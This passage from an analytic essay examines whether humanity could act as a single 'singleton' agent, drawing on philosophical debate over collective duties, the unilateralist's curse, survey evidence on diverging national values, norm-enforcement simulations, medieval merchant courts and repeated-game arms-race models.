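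Wringe argues that humanity can have a duty without already being organised as an agent, as long as it has the potential to become one. He compares it to a borrower who has no cash but must still repay a loan because she can go to the bank. Humanity could in principle organise itself, though he leaves open whether that would be good. A critic might say that forming an agent is an act, so a group that is not yet an agent could never do it. Wringe answers that, by this reasoning, no group agent could ever have come into existence, and that individuals create group agents by what they do separately.

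He also considers the argument that a duty makes no sense unless someone can take it into account when deciding what to do. He accepts this but thinks the group's members can be the ones who do so. One might hold, for example, that the German people had a duty in 1945 to bring Nazi leaders to justice under the law. No individual German could do that, and no functioning state existed to do it for them. But individuals could take the duty as a reason to help set up a state with just courts.

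Schwenkenbecher objects that this treats two duties as one. Individuals may have a duty to form a group agent, and the new agent may then have a duty to solve the problem, but the individuals cannot have a duty to ensure that it does so, because its aims may differ from theirs. The discursive dilemma supports her objection, since a group that votes on premises can adopt a ban that most of its members oppose. She also doubts that humanity can act jointly without an organisation, because its members would need a shared goal and reason to believe that the others would do their part. She admits that this doubt concerns present circumstances, not what is possible in principle.

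She does describe one way unorganised parties might get started. If two states each promise "I will disarm if you will", neither has to move first, and both may wait for ever. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposes that each should also promise to disarm if the other has made that conditional promise. Both have made it, so each is now committed unconditionally. This breaks a deadlock between willing parties but does not remove the temptation to cheat.

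Collins takes a position between the two. She thinks humanity is probably able to alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so, because obligations exist to guide decisions and humanity cannot make decisions. Wringe has continued to defend collective duties. In *What Can We Do?* (2025), he argues that people can appropriately feel collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it.

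Wringe may be right about duties, but that would not change what counts as a singleton. A duty to form a world agent would give people a reason to build one, but until they did, no one could stop an arms race.

### Deliberate steering

Some of what people want from a singleton might be possible with less unity than Bostrom's definition requires. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, argue that blind forces such as biological evolution, and later market competition, have shaped most of history. They contrast these with "deliberate steering", in which people or other agents who can foresee how future forces will interact work to satisfy large-scale preferences. If steering became strong enough to control which new forces emerged, it could keep its influence indefinitely. The title refers to this change.

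World society could act as one agent if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition understood how new forces arise, cared about the distant future and could coordinate to act on its views. People with very different preferences could still make most decisions separately, as long as they could recognise developments that nobody wanted and agree to prevent them. A liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might qualify. Assadi similarly counts a compromise among the dominant actors as a chosen future, even if it fully satisfies none of them.

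Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D compare deliberate steering with Bostrom's singleton. A society could go through the transition without solving all its internal coordination problems, while a singleton might have no preferences about the distant future and might slowly give up control. Deliberate steering therefore requires less unity than a singleton but more foresight.

The difference in unity may be smaller than it looks. To prevent a dangerous development, a diverse coalition has to judge whether the danger is real, whether the coalition can prevent it and what to do, which are the questions that divided the three blocs. The coalition could leave many other matters to its members, but it would need a procedure for answering these questions consistently, and that would make it a group agent for that limited purpose.

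In a comment on *The Choice Transition*, Elias Schmied objects that permanent steering would mean controlling all competition forever, even within the steerers' own decision-making. This seems too strong, because the steerers could choose to allow many kinds of competition. But they would have to notice in time when a harmless kind became dangerous, and a divided coalition might be slow to agree that it had.

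### How much coherence is enough

Existing governments are agents despite many contradictions in their policies. The United States supported the price of tobacco for decades after its Surgeon General warned in 1964 that smoking causes cancer. It was still a single state, because it could raise taxes, defend its borders and settle disputes between its parts. A singleton could likewise tolerate many inconsistencies in farming or education policy, but its decisions about whether to ban or license a weapon would have to be consistent.

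To act as one agent, world society needs at least a procedure, or some equally dependable process, for settling disputes about threats to its own order. Today's world does not have one. The United Nations Security Council has a procedure for dealing with threats to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself, so the procedure fails in the cases that would matter most to a singleton.

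Above that minimum, coherence is a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D say deliberate steering is too, since humanity already has some foresight, concern for the long term and ability to coordinate. They cite the framing of the US Constitution, the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations as serious attempts to shape the world, though all three had important consequences that nobody expected.

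How much coherence a singleton needs depends partly on how long it has to last. Suppose that a serious challenge arises once a decade and that the agency responds as one in nine cases out of ten. If the challenges are independent, its chance of getting through a century without failing is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If it responds as one in 99 cases out of 100, the chance rises to about 90 per cent for a century but is only 37 per cent for a thousand years. A loosely united world society might therefore qualify as a singleton for a few decades but be unable to settle humanity's long-term future.

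## Whether shared values would be enough

A world society without institutions might still meet every challenge reliably if everyone wanted the same things. This is the appeal of Bostrom's convergence case, in which all advanced cultures come to share the same goals and nobody has to overrule anybody else. But people who share a value can still go to war over it, and even people with identical aims can do harm by pursuing them separately.

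### Values that refer to their holder

In the sixteenth century King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both wanted to rule Milan, and they fought several wars over it. Immanuel Kant later joked that the two were in harmony, since they wanted the same thing.

Sharing a value may not prevent conflict if the value refers to the person who holds it. Everyone on Earth could believe "my people should control this land" and still go to war with each other, because "my people" would mean a different group depending on who said it. "As few deaths as possible" does not refer to the person who holds it, so any two people who accept it as their only aim and agree on the facts will rank outcomes in the same order.

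Bostrom's example depends on this distinction, though he does not draw it. Assadi points out that a group cannot have a collective action problem in the strict sense if every member benefits from exactly what benefits the group. This condition would hold if everyone had the same impartial values, but not if every state came to believe in putting its own interests first, because that belief creates the prisoner's dilemma.

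Many of the most common human values are about the person who holds them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about what is good, gives the example that each person wants to avoid starvation much more than they want people in general to avoid it.

Assadi suggests that wealth might make such conflicts less serious. An extra dollar usually matters less to people the richer they are. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, taking everything from an equally rich neighbour adds the same amount to your well-being however rich you both are, because it always doubles what you have. But a richer person has a better life to lose if the robbery goes wrong. Rich rivals should therefore be more willing to bargain. Assadi warns that this depends on a fact about modern human psychology that could change. The argument also fails for goods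 whose value lies in having more than someone else. For example, two states cannot both be the most powerful, however rich they become.

### The unilateralist's curse

Impartial values would remove the motive for an arms race, but people would still have to judge which acts served those values. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each country considers separately whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The average temperature falls by almost one degree.

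They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic country decides what happens, even though individual errors may cancel out on average. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits. If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table shows the results when *p* is 10 per cent, along with the chance that more than half of the actors would make the same mistake.

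| Number of actors | At least one misjudges the act | More than half misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.015% |
| 20 | 88% | under 0.001% |

If ten actors all want the same thing, and each is right nine times out of ten, at least one of them will probably take a harmful action if each is free to act alone. If they vote and accept the result, they will almost never take it. This assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same climate model, there would be only a 10 per cent chance that anyone acted, but a vote would not reduce that chance, because all ten would make the same mistake.

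The curse can also stop good acts. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each party has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a good treaty for a bad one, a good treaty has only a 35 per cent chance of coming into force. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may reflect honest disagreement about whether a resolution would do good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, for example, it argued that the resolution would get in the way of peace talks.

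An obvious remedy is to share information, but this is slow, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that could help someone make a biological weapon. People may also still disagree after hearing the same evidence. Another remedy is to agree to defer to the group. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

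A careful actor might avoid the unilateralist's curse without a meeting or vote by asking what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same act and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such an actor should be in a simple model, where both the true value of an act and each actor's error vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the value is above zero. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that the curse does not afflict all agents as such.

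Like-minded cultures might not need a parliament to avoid the curse, but they would need to share a rule about when to defer as well as a set of values, and to follow that rule even when they felt sure they were right. The more sophisticated rule also requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are, how often they make mistakes and that they are following the same rule. Voting requires less knowledge, but actors must be more willing to obey the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a country that takes part in a vote on cooling the Earth but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A well-meaning country might feel obliged to do this if it believed it was saving millions of lives.

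Some critics think the world needs more unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by one of them, notes that the original paper concedes that a general policy of deferring to others might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse partly corrected for it. Even if they are all right, this does not rescue the convergence case, because a society that cannot stop its members from acting alone lacks the powers of a singleton, even if those who act alone usually do good.

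### Why values might converge

Assadi gives three reasons why unselfish values might become more alike, without claiming that they will. One is that people may already agree more than they realise. He imagines a socialist and a conservative who both want to benefit the public but disagree about which policies would do so. Better social science might lead them to agree on policy.

Forethought accepts that many moral disputes are about facts, but doubts that the agreement beneath them goes very far. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims can support the same hospitals. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want have little to argue about while disease is common. With much better technology, the first might favour a state of constant bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, and the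 second might think this a terrible waste. Present agreement may also reflect pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Assadi's argument gives another reason to doubt that shared values would be enough. If most disagreement today is about facts, then people already have much the same values, yet they do not act as one. To do so, they would also need to settle the facts or find a way to act together while the facts were in dispute.

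His next reason is that moral realism may be true, meaning that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. If people can discover these truths by investigation, they might eventually agree about ethics as physicists agree about much of physics. Forethought replies that the truth might seem strange or even alien to most people. If believing a moral truth is enough to motivate someone, people might avoid learning one that would demand a great sacrifice. Otherwise, they could accept the truth and ignore it, as people do when they agree that they ought to give more to charity but do not.

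Forethought asks whether most people with power would converge on the correct values and be motivated to act on them. Bostrom's example requires less, because a singleton could also result if they converged on mistaken values. But they would still have to act on those values, so the problem of motivation applies in both cases.

Assadi's last reason, which does not require moral truths, is that people might all arrive at the same values if they corrected their errors, resolved their contradictions and reflected for long enough. He admits that equally good ways of reflecting may lead to different results, and that people with different starting points might reach different values even if they reflected in the same way. Forethought is more pessimistic and compares reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still near each other after ten metres,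 but far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought expects advanced AI to give people far more capacity to reflect, but notes that they might want advice only from systems that started from the same assumptions as they did, much as politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook.

Even people who agree on a great deal might still differ in important ways. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, and wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce them most efficiently. Forethought thinks it very unlikely that people reflecting separately would reach exactly the same answers.

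How much this matters depends on the coordination problem. Both utilitarians would presumably want to prevent a nuclear war, so rough agreement would be enough for that. But they might still race each other to colonise space, because each would think the other was wasting most of the resources it claimed. People with less similar values can sometimes make a deal more easily. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia can each give up something they care little about, but Annie and Bob want to use the same things in incompatible ways. Forethought therefore puts more hope in compromise among people who disagree than in universal agreement. But if the parties don't share values, something else has to keep the compromise in place when one side would gain by breaking it.

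### What surveys show

The best available evidence does not show national values converging. The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to national samples since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed its answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. For each of 40 questions that appeared in every round, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the national averages were spread.

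The spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most for those about tolerance and personal freedom. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 per cent for euthanasia. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent round for each country, the figures were 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan.

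The set of countries in the survey changed over time, which could have produced a false trend. Jackson and Medvedev therefore looked separately at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values became more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but their distinctiveness did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Divergence seems to have slowed, but the survey does not show whether it will reverse.

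Bostrom's hypothesis is about advanced cultures, and rich countries tend to have values more like those of other rich countries. But the values of two countries can also grow further apart as both get richer. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020, while the gap between them on homosexuality widened by half. Both became more accepting, but Canada changed more, from 0.49 to 0.74, compared with 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Societies that change more slowly might catch up later, though average views on the most divergent questions hardly changed across Asia and Africa.

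Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. The standardised association between being close on the map and having similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. If this continued, the world might divide into several blocs, each fairly united in its values, and a war between blocs could be more dangerous than one between individual countries.

These results don't show that convergence is impossible. Forty years is a short time, and survey respondents have not had the long period of reflection that Assadi has in mind. Answers diverged most on questions about family life and personal morality, and two countries can disagree about divorce while both wanting to avoid a nuclear war. But the results are evidence against the common expectation that trade, travel and foreign media will bring the world's values together without deliberate effort.

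### Imitation and common goals

Institutions can become more alike even when values do not. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argue that many features of modern states come from worldwide models of what a state should be. These models include purposes such as equality, economic progress and human development, and there is often surprisingly wide agreement about them. The paper reviews evidence from many policy areas rather than testing the theory on a single sample, so it is better evidence of how widespread copying is than of how much copying changes what states do.

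*World Society and the Nation-state* describes modern states as isomorphic, meaning that they take similar forms, and decoupled, meaning that their practice differs from their official commitments. For example, every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but child labour remains common in many of the countries that ratified it. *The World Polity and Political Culture*, a later chapter in the same tradition, suggests why governments accept such models so readily. Adopting one need not cost much or require a country to reorganise its society, and it can bring legitimacy, aid and loans. A government may therefore set up a ministry to qualify for a loan rather than to pursue the ministry's stated purpose.

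Imitation can be part of a conflict. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany built similar ships, and the two navies became more alike because each country feared the other. States that copy one another share a goal only if they would also change course together when what they copied stopped serving that goal. Germany and Britain would not have, and a country that copies a constitution to appear respectable probably would not either.

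The economist Robin Hanson describes something closer to collective choice. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he argues that the people who influence policy in different countries increasingly belong to one worldwide elite, whose informal opinion, when it has one, usually prevails over that of experts. As a result, he says, policy has varied far more over time than from place to place, and the range of ideas taken seriously is not much wider worldwide than within one country. Assadi cites the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries as a possible example, and reports Hanson's suggestion that such an elite could gradually turn into a kind of world government. In another post, *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson criticizes elite intellectuals for encouraging so much regulation that they have severely limited evolutionary pressures, though limiting such pressures is one of the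 things Bostrom wants a singleton to do.

If Hanson is right, informal agreement among influential people can restrain competition without a treaty or a world police force. But his evidence consists mainly of broad observations, and there are large exceptions. France, for example, gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Cloning is also an easy case, since no country expects to lose a war because its rivals have cloned people. An elite whose views change with fashion might drop restrictions as casually as it adopted them, and it has no settled way to deal with people who ignore its opinion.

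In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try this, but their disapproval had not stopped him. Many condemned him, and the following year a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

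## A moral code that enforces itself

He Jiankui could hardly have edited the embryos if every clinic, supplier and colleague had thought it wrong and refused to work with anyone who tried it. Even a scientist who saw nothing wrong with the experiment would have needed their help.

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would work in much the same way. Its followers favour one another, perhaps by lending to each other more cheaply or coming to each other's defence. This preference is worth little while they are few, but as their numbers grow, outsiders lose more by staying out, until joining benefits even people who care nothing about the code's aims. Unlike converged values, such a code could therefore bind people who want different things.

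Bostrom doesn't say how many followers this would take or how good their monitoring would have to be. His 2004 paper cites an unpublished manuscript by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller on a scenario of this kind.

### When joining pays

How many followers the code needs depends on how well they can spot outsiders. In an invented model, people meet in random pairs. A follower gives help worth *b* to any partner she takes for a follower, at a cost of *c* to herself. Followers always recognise one another, but they detect an outsider only with probability *d*, and otherwise help him by mistake. Outsiders help nobody. If a share *x* of the population follows the code, the average results per meeting are:

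- for a follower, *x*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *x*)(1 − *d*)*c*
- for an outsider, *x*(1 − *d*)*b*

The follower gains from meeting other followers and loses whatever she wastes on outsiders who fool her. The outsider gains only when he fools someone. Following the code pays better when

*x* > *c*(1 − *d*) / (*d*(*b* − *c*)).

The table gives this threshold when help is worth 3 to the person who receives it and costs 1 to give.

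| Chance of detecting an outsider | Share of followers above which joining pays |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 75% |
| One in three or less | Joining never pays |

Cutting the chance of detection from 80 to 40 per cent makes the threshold six times as high. If the chance is below one in three, outsiders do better even when almost everyone else follows the code, because they get so much help by mistake. In general, the code can spread only if *d* is greater than *c*/*b*. This fits Bostrom's view that better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to build.

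The code is also hard to establish. With 80 per cent detection and only 5 per cent of people following the code, a follower loses 0.09 per meeting on average and an outsider gains 0.03, so followers have a reason to abandon it. They can avoid this problem by dealing with each other more often. If outsiders hardly ever meet a follower, they gain almost nothing, and followers do better than outsiders once about 9 per cent of their own meetings are with other followers. A sect or a guild could manage that even if it made up a tiny fraction of humanity.

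Rival codes could grow in the same way. If the followers of two codes mixed freely, the larger group would offer more and tend to absorb the smaller. But if each group dealt mainly with its own members, both codes could last indefinitely. The world would then have two blocs instead of a singleton.

Followers in this model lose nothing by punishing an outsider, because refusing to help saves them *c*. But refusal hurts only people who need help. A large state that could feed and arm itself might put up with exclusion while it built a forbidden weapon. To stop it, followers would need to impose sanctions, blockade its ports or go to war, all of which would hurt them too.

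### Who punishes those who fail to punish

When punishing offenders is a burden, it creates a new collective action problem. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishers provide a public good. People who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others benefit from the resulting good behaviour without that burden. They therefore do better than the punishers, and punishment tends to die out.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), studied this problem with a computer simulation. He says a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. In his game, each of 20 players has four opportunities to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Anyone who sees the cheating can punish it, in which case the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

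Each player has two traits. Boldness determines how much risk of detection the player will accept in order to cheat, and vengefulness is the probability that the player will punish a cheater. Both start at random levels. After each round of four opportunities to cheat, the computer copies the strategies of successful players, drops those of unsuccessful ones and makes a few random changes.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations. One run ended with a partial norm against cheating, two with little boldness and little vengefulness, and two with a great deal of cheating and almost no punishment. He found a common pattern in all five. At first, players were vengeful enough that cheating hurt the cheater's score, so boldness fell. But punishing others also lowered the punisher's score and brought no direct benefit, so vengefulness fell as well. Players could then cheat safely, and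 boldness rose again.

He next added a metanorm, a rule that people must punish those who fail to punish. One of his examples is a 1930 lynching in Texas, in which a mob burned down a courthouse with a black prisoner inside. When a white onlooker said it was a shame, someone knocked him down with a bottle and broke several of his teeth. With this rule added to the game, a player who saw cheating and let it pass could also lose 9 points, and whoever punished him lost 2, as before. All five runs now ended with a firm norm against cheating.

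This result depends on enough vengefulness at the start and on Axelrod's assumption that each player is as ready to punish the lenient as to punish cheats. Without that link, players could first stop punishing the lenient, and then stop punishing cheats once that was safe. Axelrod guesses that the two tendencies go together in real people, but he calls the whole mechanism speculative.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's simulation and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which the computers of 1986 could not have done. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

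Enforcement starts to weaken once cheating has become rare. By then players cheat only when few others are likely to see them, so a witness who lets them off is also unlikely to be noticed. Lenient players avoid the burden of punishing at little risk to themselves, and their strategy spreads. Once enough players are lenient, cheating becomes advantageous again. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance during long periods without cheating, because vengeful players then have no advantage.

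The outcome also depended on the payoffs. In one round of Axelrod's game, a player could gain at most 3 points by cheating but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo thought it more realistic to divide the points lost when someone punished the lenient by ten, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who let the lateness pass. With that change, the norm collapsed quickly. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 instead made the norm last in almost every run, because more frequent cheating gave players more chances to catch anyone who was lenient.

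This is discouraging for a code meant mainly to prevent rare catastrophes. Axelrod thinks that social norms are often best at preventing many small offences that are easy to punish, and that laws often work better against rare, large ones, such as a secret weapons programme. Followers of the code could stay alert by staging false violations, much as airports send testers with fake weapons through security, but someone would have to organise the tests and keep them secret.

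Real people may be better enforcers than Axelrod's players. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field evidence that people punish those who don't cooperate, even in one-off encounters. But someone who would scold a queue-jumper might not want his country to risk a war to punish another. Axelrod describes how the United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline after the Soviet Union supported the suppression of Poland's Solidarity movement. The allies refused because they did not want to bear the cost. In 1982 the United States punished foreign companies that defied the ban, but it lifted the sanctions within months, and the pipeline went ahead.

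### A code that no one can repeal

If metanorms work, they can sustain bad rules as well as good ones. *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, published in 1992 by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, models people who cooperate, punish those who don't, and also punish those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this behaviour is stable once it is common, because anyone who abandons it does worse. The same is true of any costly behaviour that people enforce this way, whether or not it benefits the group.

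Suppose a code requires each of 20 villages to spend 5 days a year repairing a wall that protects nobody. If a village refuses, each of the others does it damage equal to one day's work, because they fear being punished themselves if they don't. A village that stops alone saves 5 days but loses 19. If all 20 stopped, each would be 5 days better off. If the villages that stopped didn't punish one another, 15 stopping together would break even, since only 5 villages would be left to punish them. At least 16 would have to stop together to gain anything. If the code also punished criticism of the wall, a village would risk punishment just by looking for 15 others to join it.

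People have died following rules they disagreed with. Before his duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote down his reasons to refuse: the law forbade duelling, he had a wife, children and creditors to think of, he bore Burr no ill will, and he had little to gain. He accepted because he believed he could be useful in public life only if he conformed to public prejudice, and Burr killed him. No one could repeal the custom of duelling, even though it was already illegal.

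Everyone may enforce a code that benefits only some of them. Axelrod simulated two groups, one twice as large as the other and less vulnerable to punishment. With metanorms, the stronger group could make the weaker one comply much more easily than the other way around. He adds that a norm is easier to start if it serves a powerful few, because their own punishments may be enough to establish it.

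When there are many societies, a harmful code can put its followers at a disadvantage. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, suggest that many people are disposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when the punishers end up worse off than other members. Competition between groups could explain why this disposition survives, since groups that enforce useful norms may replace those that don't. A worldwide code would have no rival to replace it, and Bostrom recognises that a bad singleton would lack this kind of correction because people would have no more successful society to copy or escape to.

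Harmful norms do sometimes disappear without a legislature. Duelling has almost vanished, and Axelrod notes that opposition to colonial rule became a worldwide norm within about two decades of the Second World War. In China, reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. This solved the problem of the 16 villages, because families could abandon the custom together without ruining their children's chances of marriage. The reformers could also point to countries where nobody bound feet, whereas people under a worldwide code might have only history books to show them that life could be different.

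Repeal would be harder still if people came to want to follow the code for its own sake. Bostrom suggested in a 2004 paper that a singleton could control distant space colonies by giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and requiring them to pass it on to their descendants. That might prevent rebellion, but if the laws contained a mistake, the colonists would not want to correct it.

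### Hart's three defects

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that any society with customs but no legal system would have similar problems. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he calls rules that require or forbid actions, such as a rule against theft, primary rules. A society with only primary rules would be uncertain what its rules were, unable to change them deliberately, and inefficient at enforcing them. Hart believed that only a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could live successfully this way. Bostrom's code, however, would have to serve billions of strangers and deal with new technologies.

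Hart's remedy for each defect is a secondary rule, which is a rule about the primary rules.

| Defect | Example in a worldwide code | Secondary rule | What it requires at a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Followers disagree about whether a ban covers a new technology | Recognition: how to identify a valid rule | An agreed text |
| Static | Nobody can lift a ban that has become harmful | Change: how to make and abolish rules | A procedure for amendment |
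| Inefficient | Followers disagree about who broke the ban, or wait for others to act | Adjudication: who decides whether someone broke a rule | A judge whose verdict others accept |

Uncertainty about what the code requires would make it less attractive as well as harder to enforce. The threshold model assumes that followers always recognise one another. If they disagreed about the requirements, they would sometimes mistake sincere followers for outsiders, and membership would be worth less.

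An agreed text doesn't need a government. Hart says that in a simple society it could be a list carved on a public monument. But people would still argue about what the words meant, and they would need a way to amend the list. Followers could change the code by each adopting a new version when they liked it, but if they split between versions, there would no longer be a singleton. The digital currency Bitcoin works roughly like this, since every participant's software rejects transactions that break the rules, and no office can order everyone to accept new rules. In 2017, after a long dispute about how many transactions the system should handle, some participants adopted different rules and Bitcoin split into two currencies.

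To avoid a split, followers would probably need a body whose amendments they all accepted, and judges to settle disputes. Such a code would have two of the four marks of government, standing organs and a claim to authority, but not necessarily a monopoly of force. Hart treats official punishment as a further step, which most legal systems took only after they had ways of reaching authoritative judgments. His remedies therefore bring back much of government but leave open whether judges could work without police.

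### Judges without police

The law merchant, a body of commercial rules in medieval Europe, seems to show that they could. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how merchants could trust strangers at the fairs of Champagne, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants often brought samples and promised to deliver the rest later. If the goods were poor, the buyer might win a judgment, but by then the seller could be beyond the court's reach.

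In principle, merchants could police one another by refusing to deal honestly with anyone who had cheated in his previous trade, no matter who the victim was. A merchant who failed to do this would face the same treatment from the next person he met. Milgrom and colleagues prove that such a metanorm can keep trade honest if merchants value future business enough and know how others have behaved, but at a large fair they would not know this. In the extreme case, where no two merchants ever meet twice and nobody knows anyone's history, the model predicts that everyone will always cheat.

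A judge who keeps records can solve this problem. Before each deal, a merchant pays the judge to check whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner does, the merchant refuses to trade honestly with him. If a partner with a clean record cheats, the victim can complain to the judge, who awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge then records the refusal and nobody will deal with him honestly again. Merchants have a reason to consult the judge because only those who do can complain if someone cheats them.

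The damages must be high enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile for the victim, but not so high that the cheat would rather abandon trade than pay. Suppose that an honest deal brings a profit of 1, a query costs one third, and a merchant values each period's profit at 90 per cent of the previous period's. His future trade is then worth ⅔ × 0.9/0.1, or 6. If cheating brings him 7 instead of 1, he gains 6, so a judgment that costs him 6 is just enough to deter him, and it is also the most he would pay to keep trading. If he could gain more than 6 by cheating, the system would fail.

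Nobody in the model uses force, so it addresses the inefficiency Hart complained about without needing police. The judge still has considerable power. He could threaten to ruin an honest merchant's reputation unless the merchant paid him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, partly because a judge has valuable business to lose if he damages his own reputation. At Champagne, a merchant who distrusted the judge could also trade elsewhere. If one register controlled access to the world economy, no one could escape its keeper, who would have something close to the power to govern.

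The historical case is much weaker than the model. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne had four levels of courts and, by the 1170s, had appointed fair-wardens. By the 1260s, these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. In 1149, after a French nobleman seized the goods of merchants traveling to the fairs, the count offered to help the regent of France march an army against the nobleman. Some research even doubts that the law merchant existed as a legal code, according to Truth on the Market's review of the 1990 paper, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*.

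The fairs still provide some evidence that exclusion can work where force is hard to use. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants travelling to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims were compensated. His fair-wardens later made a similar threat against Artois. Merchants could also choose among the count's courts, town courts and church courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair judgments. Justice at Champagne therefore came from several courts, but it relied on governments, and the threat of exclusion was serious because the count controlled who could attend.

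A worldwide code could use the same threat against a state that depended on foreign trade, and governments could write it into a treaty. The threat would be least effective against a state that expected to win a war. Unlike a merchant who cheated his customers and still needed new ones, a conqueror could take what others refused to sell.

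## Binding agreements among powers that keep their own governments

Independent powers might keep an agreement without any authority above them, provided each expects to deal with the others for a long time. If a state's rivals refrain from building new weapons only as long as it does, it could lose years of their restraint by building one. Even a state that expects to win a war, and so may not care whether others will trade with it, has to consider whether they will arm.

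### The threat of retaliation

In the arms race with payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 2, both states arm if they meet only once. If they face the same choice every year, each can promise not to arm unless the other does, and then to arm forever. Whether these promises prevent arming depends on δ, the weight a state gives to next year's result compared with this year's. δ is close to 0 for a state that ignores the future and close to 1 for a patient one, and it falls if the state doubts that there will be a next year.

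A state that always holds back gets 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that arms gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year. Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so δ must be at least one half. A state that cheats gains an extra 1 now and loses 1 in each later year, and when δ is one half, those later losses add up to 1 after discounting. The threat is also believable, since a state whose rival will arm every year gets 2 by arming and only 1 by holding back.

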